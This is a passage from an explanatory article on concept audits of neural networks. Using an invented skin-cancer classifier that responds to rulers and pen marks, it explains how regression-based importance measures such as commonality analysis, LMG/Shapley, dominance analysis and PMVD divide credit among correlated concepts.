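# Dividing credit for a neural network's decision among correlated human concepts

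## What a concept audit asks, and why correlated concepts are a problem

A concept audit measures how far a trained neural network's decisions depend on concepts, which are properties that people can name, such as a patient's sex, the setting of a scanner, or the presence of a ruler in a photograph. An auditor collects examples, labels each one for the chosen concepts, runs the network on them, and computes an importance score for every concept. But concepts tend to occur together, and then the same part of the credit could go to any of several concepts. Statisticians have known about this problem in regression since at least the 1960s and call it relative importance.

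An older kind of explanation highlights the pixels that mattered to a network's decision about one image. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, argue that pixels are often the wrong level of abstraction for a human reader. They describe an experiment in which fifty people had to tell apart two image classifiers, one that relied on a caption printed in the picture and one that relied on the object shown. With pixel maps, 52% of people answered correctly, about what guessing would give, while people using concept scores were almost always right.

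### A skin-cancer classifier

Suppose a network takes a close-up photograph of a mole and returns a score for melanoma. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) reports ruler markings in 3,445 and surgical ink in 621 of the 25,331 skin images in ISIC 2019, a public collection that researchers worldwide use for training. Clinicians use rulers to show size and ink to outline an area of interest. Neither is a sign of disease, but a doctor who is worried about a mole plausibly has more reason to measure and mark it. A network trained on these images may therefore pick up the ruler or the ink as a cue.

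Inside the network, the image passes through a series of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the list that a layer computes for a given image is that layer's representation of the image. In DenseNet-121, a common image network, the last representation before the output has 1,024 numbers. The final step, which Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, call the prediction layer, multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

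logit = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄h₁₀₂₄ + b

Here the h's are the representation, the w's are weights learned in training, and b is a constant. The logit is the network's raw score for melanoma. A standard formula turns it into a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 50% and a logit of 2 becomes 88%.

The 1,024 numbers aren't labelled with concepts such as "ruler", so the auditor needs an audit dataset to connect them with concepts. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a set of examples held out from the training data and labelled with the concepts and the outcome. The importance scores are computed from this dataset, so if rulers and pen marks tend to appear together in it, that correlation affects the scores, whatever the network does with either.

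### Readable from a layer, or relied upon

A network relies on a concept if changing that concept alone would change the network's output. Researchers have come close to running this experiment with skin images. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a test of a network approved as a medical device in Europe, on 130 moles photographed with and without violet pen marks. The network correctly classified 84.1% of the benign moles as benign without the marks, but only 45.8% of the same moles with them, so the marks caused the drop.

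Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, tested rulers in the same way, digitally adding six manufacturers' scale bars to images of 130 moles. Without a bar, a market-approved network correctly classified 87.9% of the benign moles as benign. Four of the bars reduced that figure to between 0% and 43.9%, while the other two had no such effect. So a label like "ruler present" can group objects that a network responds to quite differently.

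Experiments of this kind take effort, and for many concepts, such as a patient's sex, nobody can retake the photograph with only that concept changed. It is easier to test whether the concept can be read from a layer. The auditor trains a simple model, called a probe, to predict the concept from the layer's representation. If the probe does well, the concept is decodable, but this does not show that the network uses it.

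Glocker and colleagues conclude that a network can rely on a concept only if the concept can be decoded from it, but that decodability isn't enough to show reliance. They took a network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays, froze it, and trained a new prediction layer on top to predict the patient's race. The new layer's AUC, a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was between 0.78 and 0.80 for the three racial groups. They then repeated the test with a network trained only on everyday photographs, which could not have learned anything about race from X-rays, and the AUC was 0.77 to 0.79. Even a network with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75. Much of the information the new layer used was therefore already in the images and was still there after the network processed them.

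The same holds for language. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it couldn't help with the task. Yet a probe of one of these networks could tell past from present in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same design trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information seems to have come from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with, since accuracy fell to around 61% when that design started with random vectors. A survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), calls such information "leftover", meaning that a layer carries it but no later computation uses it.

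### The regression vocabulary

The variance of the logit over an audit dataset is the average squared distance of the individual logits from their mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Standardising a variable means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives it mean 0 and variance 1. A standardised value of 2 is two standard deviations above average. Yes-or-no labels can be standardised the same way. Wegley and colleagues found rulers in about 13.6% of the ISIC 2019 images, so an image with a ruler gets a standardised value of 2.52 and an image without one gets −0.40.

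The correlation between two variables is the average product of their standardised values. It is 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 when one falls in exact proportion as the other rises, and 0 when they have no linear relation.

Linear regression approximates one quantity, here the logit, by a weighted sum of others, here the concepts. The weights, called coefficients, are those that minimize the average squared error. R² is the share of the logit's variance that the weighted sum reproduces. With a single concept, R² is the square of the correlation. In the labels that Rane and colleagues used for ISIC 2019, for instance, "ruler" and "melanoma" correlate at 0.18, so the ruler label accounts for about 3% of the variance in the melanoma label.

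That relation is weak, which is not unusual for this kind of picture. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, labelled rulers, ink and five other artifacts by hand in 2,594 ISIC images and found only modest correlations with malignancy. Correlations among medical findings can be stronger. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) wanted a classifier that they knew detected only the blue-whitish veil that dermatologists look for over some melanomas. They formed a high group and a low group of training images by their veil scores, but the groups differed by 0.33 standard deviations in veil and by 1.22 in visible blood vessels. A classifier could learn to separate the groups by the vessels, and a high score for "veil" or for "vessels" would then be hard to interpret.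 Rahman and colleagues note that an association with one concept can stand for another. In brain imaging, according to Rane and colleagues, clinical, demographic and socioeconomic variables are generally strongly interdependent.

### An example with two concepts

The problem is easiest to see in a case where nothing about the network is in doubt. Suppose that the skin classifier's logit is

logit = 2 × ruler + 1 × pen mark

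where both concepts are standardised and the constant is zero. To keep the arithmetic simple, let them take any value, as if the labels recorded how much ruler and how much ink an image shows. The formula is invented. In the example it is also the whole truth about the model: one standard deviation more ruler, with the ink unchanged, raises the logit by 2, and one more of ink, with the ruler unchanged, raises it by 1. The two concepts together have an R² of 1.

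An auditor could now set out to divide any of three things between the ruler and the pen mark.

One is the logit of a single image. If an image has a ruler value of 1.5 and a pen-mark value of 0.5, its logit is 3.5. Relative to an average image, whose logit is 0, the ruler term contributes 3 and the pen-mark term contributes 0.5. This sum does not include the correlation between the concepts.

Auditors who want a statement about the classifier in general can also try to explain why the logit varies across the audit dataset, with some images scoring high and others low. One way is to regress the logit on the concepts, as Rahman and colleagues do in one of the methods they compare.

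The auditor may also divide up the variation of an earlier layer's representation, as Rane and colleagues do for a series of layers ending with the logit. The result can be very different from the result for the logit. Suppose the last representation before the logit consists of three uncorrelated numbers, equal to the standardised values for ruler, pen mark and body hair. Each can be decoded perfectly and accounts for a third of the layer's variance. But the prediction layer multiplies them by 2, 1 and 0, so the logit does not depend on body hair at all.

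For the variance of the logit, everything turns on the correlation. Consider an image with ruler and pen mark both at 1. Its logit is 3, and its squared distance from the mean is 9. The ruler alone would have given 2² = 4 and the pen mark alone 1² = 1. The remaining 4 arises because the two push the same way and the sum gets squared. Now consider an image with the ruler at 1 and the pen mark at −1. The logit is 1, its square is 1, and the extra amount is −4. If the concepts are uncorrelated, these extra amounts cancel out over the dataset. If images with more ruler also tend to have more ink, the positive ones win. Averaging over all images gives

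variance of the logit = 2² + 1² + 2 × 2 × 1 × correlation = 4 + 1 + 4 × correlation

| Correlation of ruler and pen mark | Ruler term | Pen-mark term | Cross term | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 3.2 | 8.2 |
| −0.8 | 4 | 1 | −3.2 | 1.8 |

When the correlation is 0, the ruler accounts for 4 of the 5 units, or 80%, and the pen mark for 20%. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, notes that the question of relative importance has a simple and unique answer whenever the predictors are uncorrelated. The measures that statisticians had proposed by the late 1960s all agree in that case, but they can differ widely once the predictors correlate.

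The example uses a deliberately high correlation of 0.8. ISIC 2019 has 3,445 ruler images and 621 inked ones, so the correlation between yes-or-no labels for these two artifacts could not exceed about 0.40, even if every inked image also contained a ruler. At 0.8 the total variance is 8.2. The ruler term is still 4 and the pen-mark term 1, and the other 3.2 units, 39% of the total, come from the cross term. This term is a product that includes both coefficients and the correlation, so it vanishes if any of the three is zero. Nothing in the formula assigns it to the ruler or to the pen mark.

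Knowing more about the network would not help us divide the cross term, since the network in the example is completely known and only the images differ between rows of the table. The choice of how to divide it can change the shares a lot. The ruler's share is 88% if it receives the whole cross term, but if the pen mark receives it instead, the pen mark has the larger share, 51%, although the logit is half as sensitive to it as to the ruler. With a negative correlation, it is awkward even to speak of shares, because the ruler term alone (4) is larger than the variance to be divided (1.8).

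Real audits have many such terms. For any number of concepts with coefficients β, variances v and pairwise correlations ρ, Grömping writes the variance as

Σ βⱼ²vⱼ + 2 Σ βⱼβₖ√(vⱼvₖ) ρⱼₖ + σ²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of concepts and σ² is the part that none of them explains. Two concepts make one pair. The 30 concepts with which Rane and colleagues audited their brain-scan models make 435. Any audit that reports one percentage per concept, and has those percentages add up to the explained variance, has already settled what happens to every one of these cross terms, and what an auditor may justifiably do with them is the question on which the meaning of the percentages depends.

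## What a concept explains alone and what it adds to the others

Before dividing credit between the ruler and the pen mark, an auditor can measure how much each explains alone and how much it adds to the other. This takes only ordinary regressions of the logit on one concept, on all the concepts, and on all but one. The auditor refits only the regression that predicts the logit from the labels and leaves the network unchanged. The figures below are for the invented classifier, logit = 2 × ruler + 1 × pen mark, where the two concepts have a correlation of 0.8 and the logit therefore has a variance of 8.2.

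### Marginal and conditional importance

The marginal importance of a concept is the R² of a regression on that concept alone, which equals its squared correlation with the logit. For the ruler, it measures how well someone could predict the logit from only the amount of ruler in each image. Images with one standard deviation more ruler have, on average, 0.8 standard deviations more ink, so their logits are higher by 2 for the ruler and 0.8 for the ink, or 2.8 in total. The ruler alone therefore explains 2.8² / 8.2 = 95.6% of the variance. The same calculation for the pen mark gives 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6, so the pen mark alone explains 2.6² / 8.2 = 82.4%.

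The conditional importance of a concept is the amount by which R² falls when the auditor removes that concept and refits the regression on the others. Both concepts together explain 100% of the variance, so removing the ruler lowers R² by 100 − 82.4 = 17.6 percentage points, and removing the pen mark lowers it by 4.4.

Statisticians know this fall in R² as the squared semipartial correlation. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, gives an equivalent definition: the squared correlation between the outcome and whatever part of the predictor the other predictors cannot reproduce. This makes it easier to see why the figures are so small. Ink predicts 0.8² = 64% of the variance of the ruler values. Only the remaining 36% can separate the ruler from the ink, and it accounts for 2² × 0.36 = 1.44 of the 8.2 units, or 17.6%. For any number of concepts,

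fall in R² for concept j = βⱼ² × vⱼ × (1 − Rⱼ²) / variance of the logit

where βⱼ is the concept's coefficient, vⱼ its variance, and Rⱼ² the share of that variance that the other concepts predict.

The regression coefficient compares images that differ in one concept and match in all the others on the list. Unlike the two R² scores, it has a sign, and the ruler's coefficient is 2 whatever the correlation between ruler and ink. But it depends on units. Grömping points out that the coefficient of a person's height becomes much larger when height is measured in metres instead of centimetres. Many researchers therefore standardise the outcome as well as the predictors. The logit's standard deviation is 2.86, so the standardised coefficients are 0.70 for the ruler and 0.35 for the ink.

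Grömping objects that standardising introduces an artificial element, and yes-or-no labels show the difficulty. In ISIC 2019, the ruler label differs by 2.92 standard deviations between an image with a ruler and one without. If half the images had rulers, the difference would be 2, so a network that responds to a ruler in the same way would get a larger coefficient per standard deviation.

| Score | Ruler | Pen mark | Sum |
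|---|---|---|---|
| Alone (squared correlation) | 95.6% | 82.4% | 178.0% |
| Added last (squared semipartial correlation) | 17.6% | 4.4% | 22.0% |
| Squared standardised coefficient | 48.8% | 12.2% | 61.0% |

With uncorrelated concepts, all three rows would sum to the R² of the full regression, here 100%. The marginal scores sum to more than that because, as *Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression* (Nathans, Oswald and Nimon, 2012) explains, they count the shared variance more than once. The conditional scores leave out the shared variance.

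The psychologist Richard Darlington called marginal importance "validity" and conditional importance "usefulness", and according to Grömping he saw merit in both. One advantage of the marginal score is that it doesn't depend on which other variables are listed. If the auditor labels a third concept, the ruler's marginal score stays at 95.6%, while its conditional score of 17.6% may change.

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, draw the same distinction for the predictions of image classifiers, without assuming linearity. In their terms, a concept is globally important if the prediction and the concept are statistically dependent. It is conditionally important if they remain dependent once the other concepts are known. In their example, "stick" may be globally important to a classifier's score for "dog", since dogs often appear with sticks, but not conditionally important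 once "tail" and "paws" are known. They note that if the prediction is a weighted sum of the concepts, being conditionally important means having a nonzero coefficient. Under both definitions, even a very small dependence counts.

### Commonality analysis

The ruler adds 17.6% and the pen mark adds 4.4%, which leaves 78% of the variance that either concept could explain. Commonality analysis, a method from the 1960s, reports this remainder as a separate item and does not divide it. For two concepts it has three parts:

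unique to ruler = R²(both) − R²(pen mark) = 17.6%

unique to pen mark = R²(both) − R²(ruler) = 4.4%

common = R²(ruler) + R²(pen mark) − R²(both) = 78.0%

The common part is 6.4 units, twice the cross term of 3.2. The other 3.2 units are the variance in each concept's own term that the other concept could predict, which is 64% of the ruler's 4 units and 64% of the pen mark's 1 unit. A regression on the pen mark alone would therefore pick up most of the ruler's own term.

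*Emotion and expertise* uses attack rate (how quickly notes follow one another), mode (major or minor) and pitch height to explain listeners' ratings of how positive or negative music sounded.

| Part | Share of the variance in ratings |
|---|---|
| Attack rate only | 12.3% |
| Mode only | 32.4% |
| Pitch height only | 2.5% |
| Attack rate and mode | 33.5% |
| Attack rate and pitch height | −1.8% |
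| Mode and pitch height | 6.8% |
| All three | −2.5% |
| Total (R²) | 83.3% |

A predictor's marginal importance is the sum of all the parts that include it. For attack rate that is 41.6%, of which only 12.3% is unique. The largest part in the table is shared by attack rate and mode, so a list with one percentage per predictor could not show it.

The drawback is the number of parts. Every non-empty group of concepts gets one, so p concepts make 2^p − 1 parts. Five concepts make 31 parts and ten make 1,023. The 30 concepts in the brain-scan audits of Rane and colleagues would make 1,073,741,823, more than anyone could read. Parts shared by many predictors can also be hard to interpret, according to Nathans and colleagues, though they think trying to interpret them can be worthwhile. An auditor with 30 concepts could still report the 30 unique shares and a single figure for everything else.

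The analysis is easy to read with two factors, and researchers now apply it to the inside of networks. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, studied robot controllers that receive camera images and a written instruction. When they changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, 86.5% to 98.3% of the attempts in simulation still went to the original object. Yet a probe could identify the newly named object from the representation almost perfectly. Jiang and colleagues then split the representation into 12 components and computed the share of each component's variance that was unique to the scene and the share unique to the named object. Training on the robot tasks had raised the scene's unique share and lowered the object's in all 12 components, at every layer they analysed from the second onward. The unique shares therefore showed a change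 that the probe's accuracy did not, but Jiang and colleagues do not claim that this change causes the failure.

### Suppression

The common part is a difference between R² values, and it is negative whenever two concepts together explain more than the sum of what they explain separately. This makes it different from the overlap between two areas that the word "common" suggests, which can't be negative.

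Suppose the skin classifier is the same but the correlation between ruler and ink is −0.5, so that images with more ink tend to show less ruler. One standard deviation more ink raises the logit by 1 directly, but it also comes with half a standard deviation less ruler on average, which lowers the logit by 1. These effects cancel, so ink alone explains 0% of the variance. The ruler alone explains 75%, and together they explain 100%. Ink therefore adds 25 percentage points to the ruler, the ruler adds 100 to ink, and the common part is 75 + 0 − 100 = −25%. An auditor who looked only at marginal scores would conclude that the network doesn't use ink, although ink still moves the logit as much as before.

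Statisticians call this suppression. Broadly, it occurs when a predictor's coefficient is larger than its own correlation with the outcome would suggest, or has the opposite sign. *Investigating bias in squared regression structure coefficients* describes a rough way to recognise it by comparing each predictor's coefficient to its correlation with the fitted values. A small coefficient with a high correlation indicates collinearity, and a large coefficient with a low correlation indicates suppression.

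Suppression also affects how to read unique shares, which sum to 125% in the example. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) computes neural networks' unique shares in explaining activity in the human visual cortex by subtracting a competing network's R² from the joint R². According to the paper, these figures are probably too high for some networks, because suppression can inflate what the joint regression explains.

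A coefficient can even change sign. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, a paper that proposes a way to score concepts from a network's gradients, give a small example with two inputs, x₀ and x₁, and two concepts:

y = x₀ + x₁

c₀ = x₀

c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁

Both concepts rise with the output in any ordinary sense. To write y in terms of the concepts, subtract c₀ from c₁, which leaves 0.1x₁, so x₁ = 10(c₁ − c₀). Putting this into the first line gives

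y = c₀ + 10(c₁ − c₀) = 10c₁ − 9c₀

No other weighted sum of c₀ and c₁ equals y, so a joint analysis has to give c₀ a score of −9. This score is correct for a change in c₀ with c₁ held fixed. If c₀ rises by 1, x₁ has to fall by 10 to keep c₁ the same, and y changes by 1 − 10 = −9. But if x₀ rises by 1 and x₁ is held fixed, y rises by 1. An auditor who had listed x₁ instead of c₁ as the second concept would therefore have found a coefficient of +1 for c₀. A concept's conditional score depends on which other concepts are listed, because only those are held fixed.

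The correlations show where the minus sign comes from. Suppose x₀ and x₁ are uncorrelated and vary equally. Then c₀ correlates with y at 0.707, c₁ correlates with y at 0.774, and the concepts correlate with each other at 0.995. *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither* gives the standardised coefficient of one of two predictors as

β₀ = (correlation of c₀ with y − correlation of c₁ with y × correlation of c₀ with c₁) / (1 − squared correlation of c₀ with c₁)

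The numerator is 0.707 − 0.770 = −0.063. So c₀ is strongly related to y, but slightly less than its similarity to c₁ would suggest. Dividing this small shortfall by the denominator, which is only 0.0099, gives a coefficient of −6.4.

Commonality analysis would not have revealed the problem. On the same assumptions, c₀ alone explains 50% of the variance and c₁ alone explains 60%, which leaves unique shares of 40% and 50% and a common part of 10%, none of them negative. Nathans and colleagues treat negative common parts as a general sign of suppression, but a coefficient can have the opposite sign to its correlation even when no common part is negative, and R² shares never show the direction of an effect. Bai and colleagues prefer to score the concepts one at a time, partly because they find the joint result unintuitive. Their formula for doing so gives 1 for c₀ and 1.09 for c₁ (the paper prints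 1.01).

### Near-copies

A good reason to trust conditional scores over marginal ones is that marginal scores can credit a concept the network ignores. Suppose the classifier ignored the pen mark, with logit = 2 × ruler, and the correlation were still 0.8. The pen mark alone would then explain 64% of the variance, only because it correlates with the ruler, while its conditional importance would be exactly 0. Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated images, where they knew which concepts affected the network. When they raised the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts from 0 to 0.6, the marginal R² of the irrelevant ones grew 8- to 16-fold. Partial R², a conditional score, showed no such rise, though it gave the irrelevant concepts some credit even at zero correlation.

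The conditional score can make important concepts look unimportant when they are strongly correlated. Suppose the auditor labels both "ruler" and "tick marks", which correlate at 0.99 because nearly every ruler has tick marks, and the network uses both equally, so logit = ruler + tick marks. Each concept alone explains 99.5% of the variance in the logit but adds only 0.5% to what the other explains. Someone who read only the conditional scores would report two unimportant concepts, although the network's output depends on nothing else.

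Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, call this effect correlation bias. They consider an outcome Y = βX + θZ + noise and show that the loss from dropping X equals β²γ², where γ² is the variance of X that Z does not predict. As X and Z become more alike, γ² and the loss both go to 0, while β stays the same. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept that this may be fine in some applications. For others, they propose estimating what the loss would be if X and Z were independent. In a linear model, that loss is β² times the variance of X, or 4 units for the ruler and 1 for the pen mark in the original example.

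The disagreement is partly about what "important" should mean. In *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025) distinguish importance to a given model from importance to the prediction task. In linear regression, if an analyst shuffles a predictor's values and keeps the fitted model, the average squared error rises by 2β² times the predictor's variance, where β is its coefficient, regardless of collinearity. If the analyst also refits the model, the other predictors can replace the lost information, and the increase in error shrinks towards 0 as collinearity grows. In a concept audit, a low conditional score means that the remaining labels can replace this one in predicting the logit, but it doesn't show whether the network would react to a change in the concept.

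Looking at marginal and conditional scores side by side does not fully solve the problem. Compare the network that uses ruler and tick marks equally with one that uses only the ruler:

| | logit = ruler + tick marks | logit = 2 × ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler alone | 99.5% | 100% |
| Tick marks alone | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| Ruler added last | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Tick marks added last | 0.5% | 0% |

Removing the tick marks and leaving the ruler would change the first network's output but not the second's. Yet no score differs between the networks by more than two percentage points. The coefficients do differ, at 1 and 1 for the first network and 2 and 0 for the second, but a coefficient's sampling error grows as the concepts become more alike. If the concepts are exact copies, their separate coefficients cannot be estimated, because ruler + tick marks, 2 × ruler, and 5 × ruler − 3 × tick marks all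 give the same logit for every image. *Feature Importance* (2023) argues that the right answer in that case is that the importance of the single variable cannot be estimated.

Removing "ruler" and "tick marks" together, however, takes R² from 100% to 0, so the audit can show that the logit varies with one or both of them. *iLOCO* (2025) uses this to test for important predictors that mask each other's importance. It adds the losses from dropping each predictor alone and subtracts the loss from dropping both. Here the result is 0.5 + 0.5 − 100 = −99%, and a value this negative reveals the pair. For two concepts, this measure is the common part of commonality analysis with the sign reversed.

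Other methods try to identify which individual predictors are useful. *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) describes correlated predictors as a long-standing challenge and applies the drop-one test to many random subsets of the predictors. The test can then detect a useful predictor in subsets that lack its copy, even if the two are perfectly correlated. But the paper acknowledges that when a subset lacks a useful predictor, a useless one that correlates with it can appear weakly useful. Conditional scores were meant to prevent this error.

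## Rules for dividing the shared part

In the invented skin classifier, where ruler and pen mark correlate at 0.8, the two concepts share 78% of the variance in the logit. To assign each concept one percentage, with the percentages adding up to R², an auditor needs an allocation rule, a convention for dividing this shared variance. The rules below all give the same percentages when the concepts are uncorrelated, but here the ruler's percentage ranges from 17.6% to 95.6% depending on the rule.

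### Sequential entry

The simplest rule is to add the concepts to the regression one at a time and credit each with the R² it adds. If the ruler enters first, it gets 95.6% and the pen mark adds 4.4%. If the pen mark enters first, it gets 82.4% and the ruler adds 17.6%. Either way the shares sum to 100%, because the first concept gets all the shared variance.

Users can easily apply this rule by accident, because R's built-in `anova` function prints exactly this decomposition. The shares then depend on the order in which the user typed the variables. Grömping considers that unacceptable except in the rare cases where the predictors have a natural order. For example, a patient's sex comes before anyone's choice of scanner setting, but rulers and pen marks have no such order. Letting a program choose the order doesn't help much. A program that always adds the best remaining predictor would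 enter the ruler first, since 95.6% is more than 82.4%, and would again credit the ruler with everything the two share.

### LMG: the average over all orders

In a 1980 textbook, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed computing the sequential shares for every possible order and averaging them. Statisticians call this rule LMG, after the three authors. Two concepts have only two orders:

ruler = (95.6% + 17.6%) / 2 = 56.6%

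pen mark = (4.4% + 82.4%) / 2 = 43.4%

Each concept therefore gets its unique share plus half of the common 78%. With more than two concepts, LMG still splits every part of a commonality analysis equally among the concepts that share it, because the first of those concepts to enter takes the whole part, and each of them is first equally often over all orders. In the music data of the previous section, for example, the LMG share of attack rate is 12.3 + 33.5/2 − 1.8/2 − 2.5/3 = 27.3%. Mode gets 51.7% and pitch height 4.2%.

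Grömping also writes the two-predictor result in terms of the coefficients β, variances v and correlation ρ. The ruler's share, in units of variance, is

β₁²v₁ + β₁β₂√(v₁v₂)ρ + ½(β₂²v₂ − β₁²v₁)ρ² = 4 + 1.6 − 0.96 = 4.64

out of 8.2. The 4 is the ruler's own term and the 1.6 is half of the cross term. The last term moves 0.96 units from the ruler, which has the larger coefficient, to the pen mark. This transfer makes the shares more equal as the correlation rises. The ruler gets 80% at a correlation of 0, 69.1% at 0.4, 56.6% at 0.8, and close to 50% when the concepts are nearly identical, although its coefficient is twice the pen mark's throughout.

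LMG is the same thing as a rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together, when one knows what every possible group of them could have earned. Shapley's answer, the Shapley value, is a player's average contribution on joining the group, over all orders of joining. If the players are concepts and the payoff of a group is the R² of a regression on those concepts, the formula is

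share of concept j = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ R²(S and j) − R²(S) ]

where p is the number of concepts, the sum runs over every set S of the other concepts, and |S| is the number of concepts in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the concepts in S come before j. Those concepts can stand in |S|! different orders, the ones after j in (p − |S| − 1)! orders, and all the concepts together in p! orders. With three concepts, what a concept explains alone has a weight of 1/3, what it adds to each of the other two separately has a weight of 1/6, and what it adds last has a weight of 1/3.

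*Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (Bell, Devanathan and Boyd, 2023) states that only the Shapley value combines fairness, monotonicity and full attribution, though whether these are the right conditions for regression is open to dispute. The example shows another property of the value, which is that two concepts lower each other's shares by the same amount. Adding the pen mark to the list lowers the ruler's share by 39 points, from 95.6% to 56.6%, and adding the ruler lowers the pen mark's share from 82.4% to 43.4%.

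LMG shares can't be negative if the auditor computes R² on the data used to fit the regression, because adding a predictor never lowers that R². Adding one can lower R² on new data, so shares computed there can be negative. Bell and colleagues simulated an outcome from three correlated features with true weights of 2.1, 1.4 and 0.1, and measured R² on 50 new examples. The third feature alone had an R² of −0.43, so it predicted worse than a constant. The features' LMG shares of the total R² of 0.92 were 0.59, 0.47 and −0.14.

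### Dominance analysis

Dominance analysis, which the psychologist David Budescu introduced in 1993, gives each predictor its LMG share and then compares the predictors in pairs. One predictor completely dominates another if it adds more R² no matter which of the remaining predictors are already in the regression. If it only has the larger LMG share, its dominance is called general.

With two concepts, these kinds of dominance always agree. The ruler explains more than the pen mark when each is alone and also adds more when each comes last. But suppose the auditor also labels tick marks, which correlate with rulers at 0.99. The pen mark is uncorrelated with both, and logit = ruler + tick marks + pen mark. The LMG shares are then 40.0% for the ruler, 40.0% for the tick marks and 20.1% for the pen mark, so the ruler generally dominates the pen mark. Once the tick marks are in the regression,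 though, the ruler adds only 0.4%, while the pen mark still adds 20.1%. The ruler therefore does not completely dominate the pen mark, which the LMG shares alone don't show.

The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of predictors, and Grömping doubts that so much detail is worthwhile in an analysis that is still crude. But she recommends reporting each predictor's "joint contribution", its marginal R² minus its LMG share. In the original example, this is 39 points for each concept.

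### PMVD: a weighted average over orders

If the network doesn't use the pen mark (logit = 2 × ruler) and the correlation stays at 0.8, LMG still gives the pen mark 32% of the credit, half of what it explains alone. Barry Feldman considered this a fault. He designed the proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD) to meet the exclusion requirement, under which a predictor with a coefficient of zero in the full regression gets no credit.

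PMVD averages the same sequential shares as LMG but gives the orders unequal weights. For each order, the auditor records how much of the full R² is still missing after each concept enters, except the last. The order's weight is proportional to 1 divided by the product of these amounts, so orders that reach a high R² early count for more.

In the original example, 4.4% is missing after the ruler enters and 17.6% is missing after the pen mark enters. The weights are in the ratio 1/4.4 to 1/17.6, or 4 to 1, which makes them 0.8 and 0.2:

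ruler = 0.8 × 95.6% + 0.2 × 17.6% = 80%

pen mark = 0.8 × 4.4% + 0.2 × 82.4% = 20%

For two concepts, PMVD divides the common part in proportion to the unique shares (Clouvel, Iooss and Chabridon, 2025, *Importance measures with dependent inputs*). The split depends only on the coefficients and variances, so it is 80 to 20 at any correlation. With three or more concepts, the shares do depend on the correlations.

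If the network ignores the pen mark, the pen mark adds nothing once the ruler has entered, so the order that starts with the ruler gets all the weight and the pen mark's share is 0. The weights can be uneven in less extreme cases too. In Grömping's example, three predictors have coefficients of 4, 1 and 0.3, and correlations of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The order from the largest coefficient to the smallest gets 82.8% of the weight, whereas LMG would give each of the six orders 16.7%.

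The weights are estimated from the data, so sampling error affects both them and the R² values. Grömping simulated regressions with four predictors and found that PMVD shares varied distinctly more from sample to sample than LMG shares when the predictors were positively correlated. PMVD did better for predictors whose true coefficient was zero.

### Coefficient times correlation

In 1960 Paul Hoffman proposed multiplying each predictor's standardised coefficient by its correlation with the outcome, and John Pratt later defended the rule with a set of axioms. It needs only one regression:

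ruler = 0.698 × 0.978 = 68.3%

pen mark = 0.349 × 0.908 = 31.7%

Each concept gets its own variance term plus half of the cross term, so the ruler gets 4 + 1.6 = 5.6 units of variance and the pen mark gets 1 + 1.6 = 2.6. LMG gives the ruler 0.96 units less than this and the pen mark 0.96 units more.

The rule can give a concept a negative share, because half of a negative cross term can be larger in magnitude than the concept's own term. At a correlation of −0.8, the pen mark gets 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 units out of 1.8, so the shares are 133% for the ruler and −33% for the pen mark. Many statisticians, including Grömping, reject the rule for this reason. Its current supporters treat a negative share as a sign of something abnormal and advise against drawing conclusions about importance until the analyst has found the cause.

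### Replacing the concepts with uncorrelated ones

Several rules avoid the cross term by replacing the concepts with uncorrelated stand-ins that resemble them as closely as possible. Of all sets of uncorrelated, standardised variables that one can build from the concepts, these stand-ins have the smallest total squared distance from the concepts themselves. For a correlation of 0.8, the stand-ins z₁ for the ruler and z₂ for the pen mark satisfy

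ruler = 0.894 z₁ + 0.447 z₂

pen mark = 0.447 z₁ + 0.894 z₂

Putting these into the formula for the logit gives

logit = 2 × ruler + 1 × pen mark = 2.236 z₁ + 1.789 z₂

Since z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated, the variance is the sum of the squared coefficients, 5 + 3.2 = 8.2, with no cross term. A concept's squared CAR score is its stand-in's share of the variance, so the ruler gets 5/8.2 = 61.0% and the pen mark gets 39.0%. Gibson proposed this rule in 1962, and Zuber and Strimmer arrived at it again in 2011.

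However, z₁ is not the ruler. It correlates with the ruler at 0.894 and with the pen mark at 0.447, and the resemblance gets worse as the concepts become more alike. Relative weights, which Fabbris, Genizi and Johnson each proposed independently, therefore add another step. They divide the importance of each stand-in among the original concepts according to the squared correlations, which here are 0.8 and 0.2:

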